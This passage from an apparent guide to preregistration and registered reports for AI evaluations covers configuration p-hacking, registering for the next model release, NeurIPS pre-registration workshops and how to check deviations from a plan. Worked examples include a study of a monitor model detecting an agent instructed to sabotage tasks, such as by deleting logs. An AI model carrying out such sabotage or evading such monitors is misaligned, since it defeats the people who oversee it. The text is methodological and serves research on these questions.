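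Evaluators can adapt the design to a model that is already on sale. Before trying any prompts, they would register the claim, the source of the tasks and the scoring. They would then develop the prompt on practice tasks and register the final prompt and settings. Someone outside the team would give them the test tasks only after this second registration. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could commit both registration forms to their code repository. The design works less well with a public benchmark, because earlier projects or other people's papers may have shown the team which prompts do well on it.

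### Registering for a model that does not yet exist

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes the more radical solution of running the registered test on the first qualifying model released after researchers file the plan. Outsiders must be able to apply the rule for choosing that model to any new release. The rule can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and should cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models or the new model gives too many invalid answers.

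Almost nobody can have tested the new model in advance, although its developer's staff and outside testers with early access might have. The remaining danger is that a misleading configuration (a combination of prompt and settings) will also mislead on the new model. To measure this, the researchers ran the 11 configurations of their peer-review and food-diary tasks, neither of which has a real effect to find, on 20 models in order of release. They called a result a hack if it crossed a set threshold, and checked whether the same configuration crossed it again on the next model with valid answers:

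| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in about 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In the registered run, seven configurations produced hacks on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the researchers filed their plan. Six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 was so new that the plan didn't list it among the pilot models. The researchers say that adding it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but the figure of six out of seven depends on it. A comparison starting from GPT-5.3 Chat, the previous model, would have had five hacks, all of which failed on Grok 4.20, so adding GPT-5.4 did not make the result look stronger.

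A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. The longest gap, over the winter holidays, was seven weeks.

A dishonest researcher might try to register a configuration whose hack was likely to carry over to the next model. In simulations that always registered the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had produced the most hacks so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. Limiting the plan to one company's models helped the dishonest researcher more. In the peer-review task, four of the eight hacks on Claude models carried over to the next Claude model, all four in configurations that gave the model ten reviews at once.

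Filing several private plans would be even more effective. About 27% of the food-diary hacks carried over, so if five plans succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be about 80%. The researchers point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF eventually makes registrations public.

They also show that waiting for a newer model does not remove the need to register. Four of the six models released after their registration had at least one configuration that produced a hack, and a researcher who was free to search would have found it.

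### How much of the protection is chance?

A lucky result will usually disappear in a second test, so a failure rate above 70% could largely reflect chance. The paper doesn't compare its failure rates with chance, but a rough calculation is possible for the food diaries. Suppose each score comes from 100 independent answers, each answer has a 50% chance of picking the second day, and scores are independent from one model to the next. The chance of a score of 53% or more is then 31%, so a configuration that crossed the threshold by luck would fail on the next model 69% of the time, close to the reported 72.7%.

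These assumptions are only approximately true. All the models read the same 100 pairs of diaries, and some gave fewer than 100 valid answers. The scores also stayed closer to 50% than coin tosses would. In the paper's full table, 44 of the 184 valid scores (24%) reached 53%. If hacks occurred at random at that rate, 76% of them would fail on the next model. The observed figure lies between the two estimates, so the diary results look much as they would if hacks on one model were unrelated to hacks on the next.

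The low threshold is one reason. The researchers chose 53% to detect small shifts, but they note that a score based on 100 answers must reach 59% to be statistically significant in a one-sided test. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%. Most of the others were small fluctuations that a researcher could not have published as significant.

Two nearly identical configurations show how much the threshold matters. Both used the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. One also restricted the model to its more likely words, which should make almost no difference at that temperature. The two scores were within four points of each other for every model. Yet five of seven hacks carried over to the next model with the restriction, and none of five did without it.

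The design is still useful, because it is partly meant to stop lucky results. But if luck explains most of the diary hacks, testing the same model again on 100 new pairs of diaries would probably have stopped about as many, without waiting for a new model. The researchers made a similar comparison for real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, and found that a test on the next model detected the effect about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. Repeating that comparison with no real effect would show how much protection comes from changing the model and how much from testing again.

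The peer reviews provide better evidence for changing the model. Given reviews in batches of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly labelled 11% to 13% of the human reviews as AI-written in all three batch configurations. This looks like a stable fault that a fresh set of human reviews would probably not have removed. In each configuration, the next model that gave valid answers labelled none of the reviews as AI-written.

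Models can also share faults. Only 23 of the 197 valid scores for peer reviews (12%) were hacks, but when one model produced a hack, the next model also produced one with the same configuration 26% of the time. That difference could be partly luck because there were so few hacks, but it is a reason to test more than one future model. It is also unclear how well the design would work for other tasks, since both of these involve choosing between two labels.

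### Claims about one named model

Researchers can wait for the next release to test a claim about language models in general, such as that they favour longer essays when marking. They cannot use this approach to test whether a particular model already on sale deceives its users. Finding that the next model is honest would not show whether the earlier one is, and people would still be using the earlier one.

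If a model is already on sale, it is better to keep the test tasks from the evaluators. They can learn a great deal about the model beforehand, but not how it performs on those tasks. If nobody outside the team can hold the tasks, a program can generate them from a random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next week's lottery. The team registers the program and the lottery draw it will use, so anyone can later check that the team used the right number. This stops the team from choosing tasks that favour its claim, but the team may still have learned which prompts produce the desired behaviour on tasks of that kind.

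Evaluators who expect early access to a specific unreleased model can register their plan before the developer gives them access, and the developer can confirm the date access began. The plan would then precede their first run, as in a medical trial, and their claim would still be about the model the public will use.

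## Registered reports in AI: peer review before the results

The Stage 1 review of a registered report can improve a bad plan, which preregistration alone doesn't do. AI researchers tried registered reports at three workshops between 2019 and 2021, but the format has not spread through the field as it has through psychology.

### How a study passes through the two stages

Suppose a team wants to test a monitor, a language model that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage. The team expects the monitor to catch more sabotage if it can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The team sends a journal its introduction, hypothesis and full method. It plans to instruct the agent to sabotage 300 tasks and measure how many of those runs the monitor flags with and without access to the reasoning.

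Stage 1 reviewers check whether the question matters, the hypothesis has a good basis, and the design could answer the question. One reviewer points out that a monitor could score 100% by flagging every run. The team adds 300 honest runs and agrees to compare the two versions of the monitor at settings where each flags 5% of those runs. Another reviewer asks how anyone could tell a null result from a software fault. The team adds 50 runs with blatant sabotage, such as deleting the logs, and agrees that the main comparison will count only if both versions catch at least 90% of them. If the team had only preregistered its study, it would have committed to the original design, with both flaws.

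The team may have to revise the plan several times before the editor grants in-principle acceptance and the study can begin. In the study, the monitor catches 186 of the 300 sabotaged runs (62%) with access to the reasoning and 180 (60%) without it. If the two versions disagree on 90 runs, the 95% interval for the gain is about −4 to +8 percentage points. An ordinary journal might reject such an inconclusive result, but this editor has already promised to publish it.

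At Stage 2, reviewers compare the finished paper with the accepted plan. The journal can still reject the paper, but only on limited grounds:

| What reviewers find at Stage 2 | Can the journal reject the paper? |
|---|---|
| The result is null or contradicts the hypothesis | No |
| They now dislike a method that they approved | No |
| The monitor caught only 40% of the blatant sabotage | Yes, because the test did not work |
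| The team used a different agent and didn't say so | Yes |
| The team used a different agent because the company withdrew the first one, and explained this | Usually not, if the test is still sound |
| The paper concludes that reading an agent's reasoning is useless | Yes, if the team won't correct it; the data allow a gain of 8 points |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues count the protection for approved methods as a benefit to authors, who often lose months when a reviewer objects to a finished experiment. But if someone discovers a flaw after Stage 1, the journal may have to publish the study anyway, with a discussion of the flaw.

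Gundersen describes another version of the process, in which the journal publishes the plan as its own paper after Stage 1 and guarantees to publish a second paper with the results. He also mentions that the *European Journal of Personality* encourages authors to include pilot data in their plans. Including pilot data would suit AI studies, because trial runs often take few resources.

### Three workshops and 26 finished papers

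The first trial was a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). The call for papers, ICCV's *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), said that reviewers can be tempted to value small gains on benchmarks above other scientific merits. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, part of an index of computer-vision research, lists seven papers from the workshop.

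Some of the same organisers then held larger workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) described the first as a full pilot study. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, and reviewers judged the argument and experimental design.

The 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the timetable. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September. Reviewers had about a week to assess them, authors had another week to reply, and the organisers announced decisions on 22 October. Those whose proposals were accepted then had until early May 2022 to submit their results. The second review checked only that they had made a good-faith attempt to complete the proposed experiments, a looser test than the usual Stage 2 review.

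PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 finished papers, each combining a proposal with its results. Authors presented eight of the accepted studies as talks at that workshop, and seven of the eight are in the volume. The proceedings show that the 2021 workshop also led to publications, though far fewer. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues wrote that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had seemingly not led to any publications, and they didn't mention the 2020 workshop.

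The workshop published results from far fewer of the 2021 studies. The organisers accepted ten proposals, but the computer-science bibliography dblp lists only three papers with results in its entry *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues' *Preface* (2022) introduces the volume containing them. Submitting results was optional, so some of the other seven teams may have published elsewhere. Others may have run out of time or lost interest when an idea failed.

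The 2020 and 2021 pre-registration workshops showed that machine-learning researchers can complete registered reports, but it is unclear whether many want to. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, cites requests to repeat the 2020 event as a sign of strong interest, but the number of accepted proposals fell from at least 24 in 2020 to ten in 2021.

### Where researchers can submit in 2026

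*The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021), the best-known survey of AI journals, began with a list of more than 250 journals that accepted the format. Only a handful covered computer science, and none was devoted to AI. Gundersen then read the submission guidelines of the 20 highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports.

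Despite his title, Gundersen couldn't find a convincing case against the format. An earlier survey he co-wrote had found that 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental, which ruled out the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical. He ended by asking where someone could submit the field's first registered report. By then, the NeurIPS workshop had accepted its first proposals, although the volume with their results didn't come out until July 2021.

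Two AI venues announced new arrangements in 2026, but neither announcement offers to accept papers before their results are known. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) makes reproducibility research an official track of the conference. The track welcomes failed attempts to reproduce earlier findings, which should help some negative results reach an audience, but it selects from papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted.

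The other is the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It says it would like more negative results, but its announced scope and policies don't include registered reports. It will also reject, without review, most evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance.

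In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked about accepting papers on the basis of their experimental design. One of the organisers called this a low priority, arguing that foundational research is less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology. That is plausible for mathematical proofs, but the journal also welcomes rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading AI systems, where researchers have many ways to select a result. Another commenter saw some value in registered reports for expensive computational experiments.

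Researchers in neighbouring fields have more choice. LINGUIST List's *New Journal* (2026) announced in February that *Registered Reports in Linguistics* was open for submissions. That journal might suit a study comparing how people and language models handle grammar. General science journals are another possibility. *Royal Society Open Science* was already publishing registered reports in 2021, though Gundersen found none there about AI. Journals can change their policies, so a team should ask the editor before designing a study around the format.

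### Deadlines, delays and reviewers' time

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which usually review every paper once, after a single deadline. Gundersen considers a conference with several review cycles, where authors could submit a plan in one cycle and the results in another. He worries that authors would rush to finish before the last cycle. If they missed it, the conference could publish the plan alone, but readers would never learn the results.

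Software-engineering researchers avoided this problem by pairing conferences with journals. In *Registered Reports in Software Engineering* (2023), Neil Ernst and Maria Teresa Baldassarre explain that the format began in their field in 2020, at a conference on mining software repositories. By 2023, three conferences and two leading journals had adopted it. Typically, the conference reviews the plan, its authors discuss it with other researchers at the event, and a partner journal later reviews the finished paper. The journal has no annual deadline, so researchers running a slow experiment don't have to publish a plan without results. The NeurIPS workshops similarly published their finished papers in separate volumes. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that language researchers could use ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by several conferences, to send both versions of a paper to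 the same reviewers.

Delay is a bigger problem for studies of current models. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop took just under five weeks from the submission deadline to its decisions. The Alignment Journal plans a nominal four-week deadline for reviews, with a $100 bonus for each week a reviewer finishes early. Even on schedules this fast, a plan that needs two or three rounds of revision could take months. Several new models may appear in that time, and a company may withdraw the one the team meant to test.

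A team can avoid this problem by registering its study for the first eligible model released after in-principle acceptance. This won't help a team that must advise next week on whether a particular model is safe to release. That team would do better to file an unreviewed plan, or ask two outside experts to criticise a draft within a day or two.

Reviewers would also have more to do. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, the sceptic points out that researchers review each other's work, so a registered report might save computing power but not time. The defender replies that commenting on a plan takes much less time than writing a paper, and that reviewers who have read the plan will review the finished paper faster.

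The Alignment Journal's suggested payments give a rough idea of the cost. One possible starting rate is $100 per review plus $20 per page, or $280 for an ordinary nine-page paper. Stage 1 review of a five-page plan, as at NeurIPS, would add $200 per reviewer, or $600 for three reviewers. This is about 3% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI spent on its official FrontierMath Erdős runs, but 12 times the cost of a $50 experiment. As the commenter on the journal's announcement suggested, peer review before the results is much easier to justify for expensive studies.

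The comparison also leaves out rejected papers. If two conferences reject an ordinary paper before a third accepts it, three sets of reviewers read it, all after the researchers have paid for the experiments. Stage 1 reviewers could spare later reviewers some of that work by catching a serious flaw in the first review.

### Less publication bias, or more predictable studies?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend registered reports mainly as a way to avoid publication bias. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' paper doubts that reviewers would lose their preference for positive results so easily. Reviewers who still want such results can accept the plans that look most likely to produce them. Those plans will often propose small improvements to familiar methods, so the published record would contain even fewer surprises.

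The NeurIPS workshops gave reviewers reasons to favour both familiar ideas and studies with uncertain outcomes. Authors had to support their ideas with arguments from theory or published evidence, which is easier for an idea that resembles earlier successes. But the organisers also told authors to convince reviewers that even a negative result would be informative. A reviewer who applied that standard would turn down a study whose outcome everyone could guess, such as one that checks whether a much larger version of a model scores higher on a mathematics test.

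Psychology provides some evidence against the sceptic. If reviewers accepted only hypotheses with a 90% chance of being true, and studies had 80% power, about 73% of results should be positive. In psychology's early registered reports, 44% of results were positive. But many of those studies were replications of doubtful findings, so the figure may be weak evidence of how reviewers treat new ideas. For AI, someone could start by counting the positive results in the 26 NeurIPS papers and in similar papers from ordinary workshops.

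The sceptic also questions whether reviewers are unfair to negative results, since showing that a technique never works takes more evidence than showing that it can. At Stage 1, reviewers can say how much more evidence is needed. For example, they could ask a team to test its technique on three models and five datasets, so that a null result would be worth reading. If the team planned only one setting and found nothing there, it would have to amend its plan before testing others, and the sceptic fears that the extra work would discourage people.

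Researchers can also defeat the format by looking at the data first and registering only what seems to work. The defender would prevent this by having them register before they collect any data. The sceptic objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few language researchers create new datasets. The defender replies that they should create them, because the field has tuned its methods too closely to old benchmarks. Stage 1 reviewers can insist on new test tasks, which is practical for many studies but not for those that need months of work by experts.

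Authors can also bring publication bias back by abandoning studies that disappoint them, since in-principle acceptance binds only the journal. If the seven missing teams from 2021 gave up because their ideas failed, the three published papers would give too favourable a picture. The workshop's website lists all ten proposals, so readers can at least see which ones are missing and ask the authors why. A journal that keeps accepted plans secret should publish the title and the reason whenever a team withdraws.

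### Who gets credit for an idea

Researchers call rushing to publish an idea first "flag-planting." The incentive is strong because a careless first paper can be easier to publish than a careful correction. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think registered reports would ease the pressure. A team with an accepted plan can take its time over the experiments without worrying that a rival will make them unpublishable. Even without a journal's promise to publish, a team can use a private, time-stamped plan to show reviewers that it had the idea before similar work appeared.

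The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue predicts that preregistration would lead researchers to claim ideas earlier. In one example, Ann and Bob both want to test whether language models understand what a sentence takes for granted. Ann starts the experiments, while Bob rushes to register a plan. If his plan gives him a claim to the idea, Ann may give up, and Bob may never finish. Without registration, both might have done the study and checked each other's results. The defender of preregistration says Ann's work would have been wasteful duplication, but this assumes that neither of them makes mistakes. Because a plan takes less work than a paper, researchers could also claim many more ideas than they could test.

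If Ann may use Bob's published plan, a laboratory with more staff and computing power could use it too and finish before he does. Researchers who feared this would stop registering. Journals could treat the two studies as simultaneous and publish both. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would welcome this because independent studies show whether a finding is robust. The sceptic expects reviewers to resist, because they would have to disregard any similar work from the previous year or two.

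How a journal handles accepted plans could matter more than whether it reviews them. Gundersen notes that registered reports can help young researchers, who get a good publication on their CVs before completing a whole project. But counting the plan itself as a publication also rewards people for claiming an idea and not carrying out the study. The Alignment Journal requires a public preprint of every submission and plans to display manuscripts under review on its homepage. If it ever took plans as submissions under the same rules, authors would publicly claim an idea before anyone had approved the design.

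A journal could avoid most of this by keeping plans private until the results are ready and letting in-principle acceptance expire, perhaps after six months for a study of existing models. Bob would still have the journal's promise of publication during that time, but Ann wouldn't know about his plan and would have no reason to stop. Søgaard and colleagues recognise that private plans would remove the problem, but point out that two groups might then do the same study. For a cheap experiment on a language model, a second independent result is usually worth the extra computing time. For an experiment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a public plan may be better because it lets other teams offer to collaborate or choose a different question.

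There is little direct evidence on either prediction. The NeurIPS proposals offer one possible test, because the 2021 plans became public whether or not the studies were finished. Researchers could check whether other groups later took up the seven ideas that have no published results, and compare their uptake with that of similar unregistered ideas.

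## Carrying out the plan and checking the finished study

Few teams carry out a plan exactly as they wrote it, even when reviewers have approved it. A company may withdraw the model being studied, or someone may find a mistake in the plan. The plan is still useful if readers can see what changed and judge whether the change could have favoured a particular result.

### What to record when the plan changes

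If the team has not yet seen any data, it can file a new version of its plan. *Update your preregistration*, a guide for users of the psychology archive PsychArchives, explains that the new version gets its own time stamp and the old one stays on record. AsPredicted doesn't allow changes, so a team that registered there would have to file a second plan and mention the first in its paper.

Once data collection has begun, the team should write down each deviation when it happens. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, provide a table for this. Each row gives the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on how readers should interpret the results. For the timing, researchers choose one of five stages:

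1. Before data collection
2. During data collection
3. After data collection, but before anyone had access to the data
4. After access, but before anyone knew the results of the planned analysis
5. After the results were known

The later in a study researchers change the plan, the more easily the results could have influenced the change. Where possible, researchers should report the planned analysis beside the new one.

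The table has a separate part for "unregistered steps", which are decisions that the plan should have covered but didn't. For example, a plan to test whether an agent can find security flaws might have no rule for marking an answer that lists three possible flaws, one of them correct. The team could mark this answer right or wrong without departing from the plan, but readers should know whether the team decided before or after seeing the scores.

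### Twelve broken programs and a new model version

In the earlier example, the agent found 8 percentage points more security flaws in 400 programs with the review method than with the standard one. Under the team's registered rule, that gain justified using the review method in safety tests only. Now suppose someone finds two problems.

The harness records the model's version with every answer. When the team opens the logs on 4 June, it finds that the provider replaced the model after the agent had finished 250 programs. The old version is no longer available. Zhang's software, which stops when the version name changes, would have alerted the team at once.

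The team calculates the 8-point gain on 5 June. Two days later, someone reading the failed runs finds a program whose answer key lists the wrong flaw. Checking only the failures could bias the result, so the team asks two engineers who haven't seen the agent's answers to check all 400 programs. They find 12 with wrong answer keys.

| | Change of model | Broken programs |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | One named version for every run | All 400 programs on the attached list |
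| What happened | The agent ran 250 programs with the registered version and 150 with its successor | Twelve programs had wrong answer keys |
| When the team noticed | 4 June, before it knew the results | 7 June, after it knew the results |
| Reason | The provider replaced the model | The team hadn't checked the answer keys |
| What the team did | Reported results for all programs and for the registered version alone | Reported results with and without the 12 programs |
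| Risk of bias | Low, because the agent ran both methods on each program before starting the next, so both used the same version | Low, because the engineers checked every program without seeing the answers |

The team then repeats the registered calculation for each set of programs:

| Programs included | Flaws found only with the review method | Flaws found only with the standard method | Gain (95% interval) | Conclusion under the registered rule |
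|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 66 | 34 | 8.0 points (3.2 to 12.8) | Better; use in safety tests |
| 388 with correct answer keys | 63 | 33 | 7.7 points (2.8 to 12.6) | Better; use in safety tests |
| 250 run with the registered version | 40 | 23 | 6.8 points (0.6 to 13.0) | Better; use in safety tests |
| 243 run with the registered version, with correct answer keys | 38 | 23 | 6.2 points (−0.1 to 12.4) | No clear difference |

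The paper should report the result both with and without the data affected by the model change. For all the data, the team could write, "The review method found 8.0 points more flaws (95% interval 3.2 to 12.8). The provider replaced the model partway through, so this is an average over two versions." For the remaining data, it could write, "On the 243 sound programs that we ran with the registered version, the gain was 6.2 points (95% interval −0.1 to 12.4). This estimate is too imprecise to show a clear difference for that version."

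After the team removed the bad data, the estimated gain fell by less than 2 points, and the interval widened because it rests on 157 fewer programs. It would therefore be wrong to write that the gain disappeared. On the sound programs, the gain was 10.3 points with the new version and 6.2 with the old one. But the interval for the difference between those gains runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the team can't tell whether the review method helps one version more than the other.

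Because of the order of the runs, the team could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the new version of the model. If the agent had finished all 400 programs with the standard method before starting the review method, the two methods could have been run on different versions.

### When a deviation weakens a test and when it improves one

Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that researchers should not treat every deviation as a problem. A deviation can make a test more or less severe, meaning more or less likely to expose a false claim. It can also make the conclusion more valid. Lakens discusses five occasions for deviating, all of which can arise in AI evaluations:

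- an unforeseen event, such as a company withdrawing a model
- an error in the plan, such as writing "below 60%" instead of "above 60%"
- missing information, such as having no rule for answers that list several flaws
- a violated assumption, such as treating runs as independent when the agent can read its notes from earlier tasks
- a false auxiliary hypothesis (a background claim on which the test relies), such as that the grader can recognise a correct explanation

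A team weakens its test if it gets a null result, then tries several reasonable rules for excluding runs and reports only the one that gives p below 0.05. But some changes to the plan make a test more severe. For example, if a team planned to treat repeated runs of the same task as independent, switching to an analysis that allows for the correlation between them avoids the excess false positives that the planned analysis would have given.

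Removing the 12 broken programs makes the flaw-finding study more valid, because their answer keys are wrong and can't be used to judge whether the agent found the flaw. Removing them hardly affects the severity of the test, since the engineers didn't know which method each exclusion would favour.

Rubin (2025) objects that once researchers may deviate in response to their data, nobody can calculate how often their whole procedure would produce a false positive. If the team would have looked for broken programs only after a disappointing result, and not after a gain of 15 points, its error rate depends on a decision that readers never see. Lakens uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severity, and a post on her blog, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), supports his view of why researchers should preregister.

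Reporting the planned analysis largely answers Rubin's objection, because the team fixed that analysis in advance. The objection is much stronger when the team can't run the planned analysis, for example because a company has withdrawn the model. Readers then have to rely on the date of the change to the plan and the reason for it.

Teams can avoid some deviations. Willroth and Atherton recommend writing the analysis script before registering the plan and trying it on simulated data, which often reveals decisions the researchers forgot to make. They also suggest registering what to do if a foreseeable problem occurs. Zhang, for example, had two language models grade the answers in the study of invented physical worlds, and registered that a person would settle the disputed cases if the graders disagreed more than 25% of the time. The graders disagreed that often in all three worlds. The human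 verdicts matched OpenAI's model in 14 of 17 disputed cases in one world, but in only two of 12 in another. Without the rule, Zhang could have chosen whichever grader gave the more convenient result.

### How often researchers follow their plans

Medical researchers have been registering studies longer than researchers in other fields, but they often don't report the outcomes they registered. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. On average, each trial's paper correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

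Psychologists have a similar record. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. According to Willroth and Atherton's summary, 25 of the studies (93%) deviated from their plans at least once, and nine of those 25 disclosed none of their deviations. Willroth and Atherton also write that 89% of the 25 left at least one deviation unreported. No whole number of studies out of 25 gives 89%, but 24 out of all 27 would.

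These percentages don't show how many of the studies were biased. When asked why they hadn't disclosed deviations, authors said that reviewers had suggested some, that others corrected honest mistakes such as typing errors, and that others seemed too minor to mention. But when a deviation isn't reported, readers can't judge whether it was harmless or biased the results.

In a larger study, *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) checked whether the plans for 300 preregistered studies were detailed enough for someone else to carry out, and whether the papers matched them. Many plans lacked important details, undisclosed deviations were common, and the researchers found no sign of improvement over time. The deviations were mainly in data collection, statistical models and data exclusions. Evaluators of AI systems make the same kinds of decisions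 when they set rules for retries and refusals.

Plans based on more comprehensive templates were usually easier for someone else to carry out. But a post on Data Colada, a blog by AsPredicted's founders, argues that a plan should contain only what helps readers separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses. Long plans also take longer to compare with the paper. An AI team could meet both needs by putting its claims and main analysis on one page and attaching the prompts and scripts as files.

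A survey by Willroth and Atherton suggests that researchers who hide deviations to avoid editors' disapproval will face more of it if they are caught. Psychology editors rated how a deviation would affect their opinion of a paper, from 1 (significantly negative) to 5 (significantly positive). The average was 3.3 if the authors disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if it came to light during peer review. Only 34 of the 170 editors invited were included in the results, and those who answered may care more about preregistration than most. Even these editors said they compared papers with their plans only about 65% of the time.

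### How to check someone else's study

Readers therefore can't assume that an editor has made the comparison. They can do most of it themselves, in this order:

1. Find the plan. If the paper doesn't link to one that readers can open, treat the study as unregistered.
2. Compare the plan's date with the model's release and the start of data collection. If the model was already available, the researchers could have run the study before registering it.
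3. Match each headline claim to a registered one, and treat the rest as exploratory.
4. List the registered outcomes and count how many are missing from the paper.
5. Look for registered studies by the same researchers that they never published. AsPredicted helps by linking similar plans filed within days of each other.
6. Read the pilot history to see how many prompts, models and settings the researchers tried first.

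The third step matters because a paper can truthfully call a study preregistered even when its main results don't come from the plan. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, criticises a psychology paper whose abstract described the study as "pre-registered". A plan did exist, but according to the post, the statistical evidence in the paper did not come from it. Outside readers could discover this because the plan was public.

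Readers should also check that they have the right version of the plan. Zhang ran several rounds of tests, each with its own locked plan. In two of the three worlds, the headline pass rates come from later rounds, after Zhang had added a paragraph asking for a small, well-organised set of rules to the first prompt, and pass rates had risen. The paper explains this and lists the plan for each round, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

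### Checking the next-model study

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* is a good paper to try these steps on, because it links to its AsPredicted plan and gives nearly all its results in one table.

The researchers filed the plan on 25 March 2026, and the paper gives 31 March as the release date of Grok 4.20, the model for the confirmatory test. A careful reader would confirm that date in the company's announcement and check whether a trial version was available earlier.

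The headline claims need more care because most of the hacks behind them came from outside the confirmatory test. The abstract reports that over 70% of hacks (misleading results that crossed a set threshold) failed to carry over to the next model in each task. The introduction lists this rate and a second one under the words "In a preregistered experiment". But 47 of the 67 hacks behind these rates came from comparing two models that were both released before the registration, and another 13 came from the exploratory follow-up tests. Only seven came from the confirmatory test, and six of those failed to carry over.

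Six out of seven is 86%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 97% if the seven results are independent. They probably aren't, because they all compare the same two models. The registered test therefore supports the researchers' general claim, but gives little information about the exact failure rate.

The plan covered 11 configurations of two tasks, and the table gives all 22 scores for Grok 4.20, so no results from the confirmatory test are missing. However, the paper's summary of what the researchers registered doesn't explicitly mention the failure rate, their main measure. Readers can look for it in the plan's answer to AsPredicted's question about analyses. They can also check the plan's AsPredicted page for links to any similar plans filed around the same time.

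The paper includes the pilot results for all 14 earlier models, which is unusually complete. But the researchers don't say whether they tried other tasks, configurations or thresholds before choosing the registered ones. They do report results for other thresholds, which makes the choice of threshold less worrying.

### Does open code make registration unnecessary?

Some machine-learning researchers think these checks are unnecessary if the team publishes its code, because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. Vaccaro replies that open code makes a result reproducible but not necessarily credible. Readers who run the code may get the same number, but they won't learn what else the researchers tried before settling on that code.

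In the next-model study's peer-review task, for example, someone who wanted to show that AI-written reviews were common could publish only the code that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reviews in batches of ten. Others who ran it would probably get a similarly high figure and might take this as confirmation, because the code would not include the many configurations that gave figures near zero.

The best argument for relying on open code is that readers could change it to test one review at a time and see that the result depends on the batches. Open code can also expose a programming error that a registered plan would not. But readers have to guess which changes to try, and the model may have changed by the time they try them. Vaccaro therefore recommends archiving every input and output.

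A team could also publish its log of every run so that readers could count the attempts. This would remove much of the need for a plan, but readers would still have to trust that the log was complete, and they would need a dated plan to know which run the team had meant as the test. If one of 40 logged runs has p = 0.03, for example, the log alone doesn't show whether the team chose that run before or after seeing its result.
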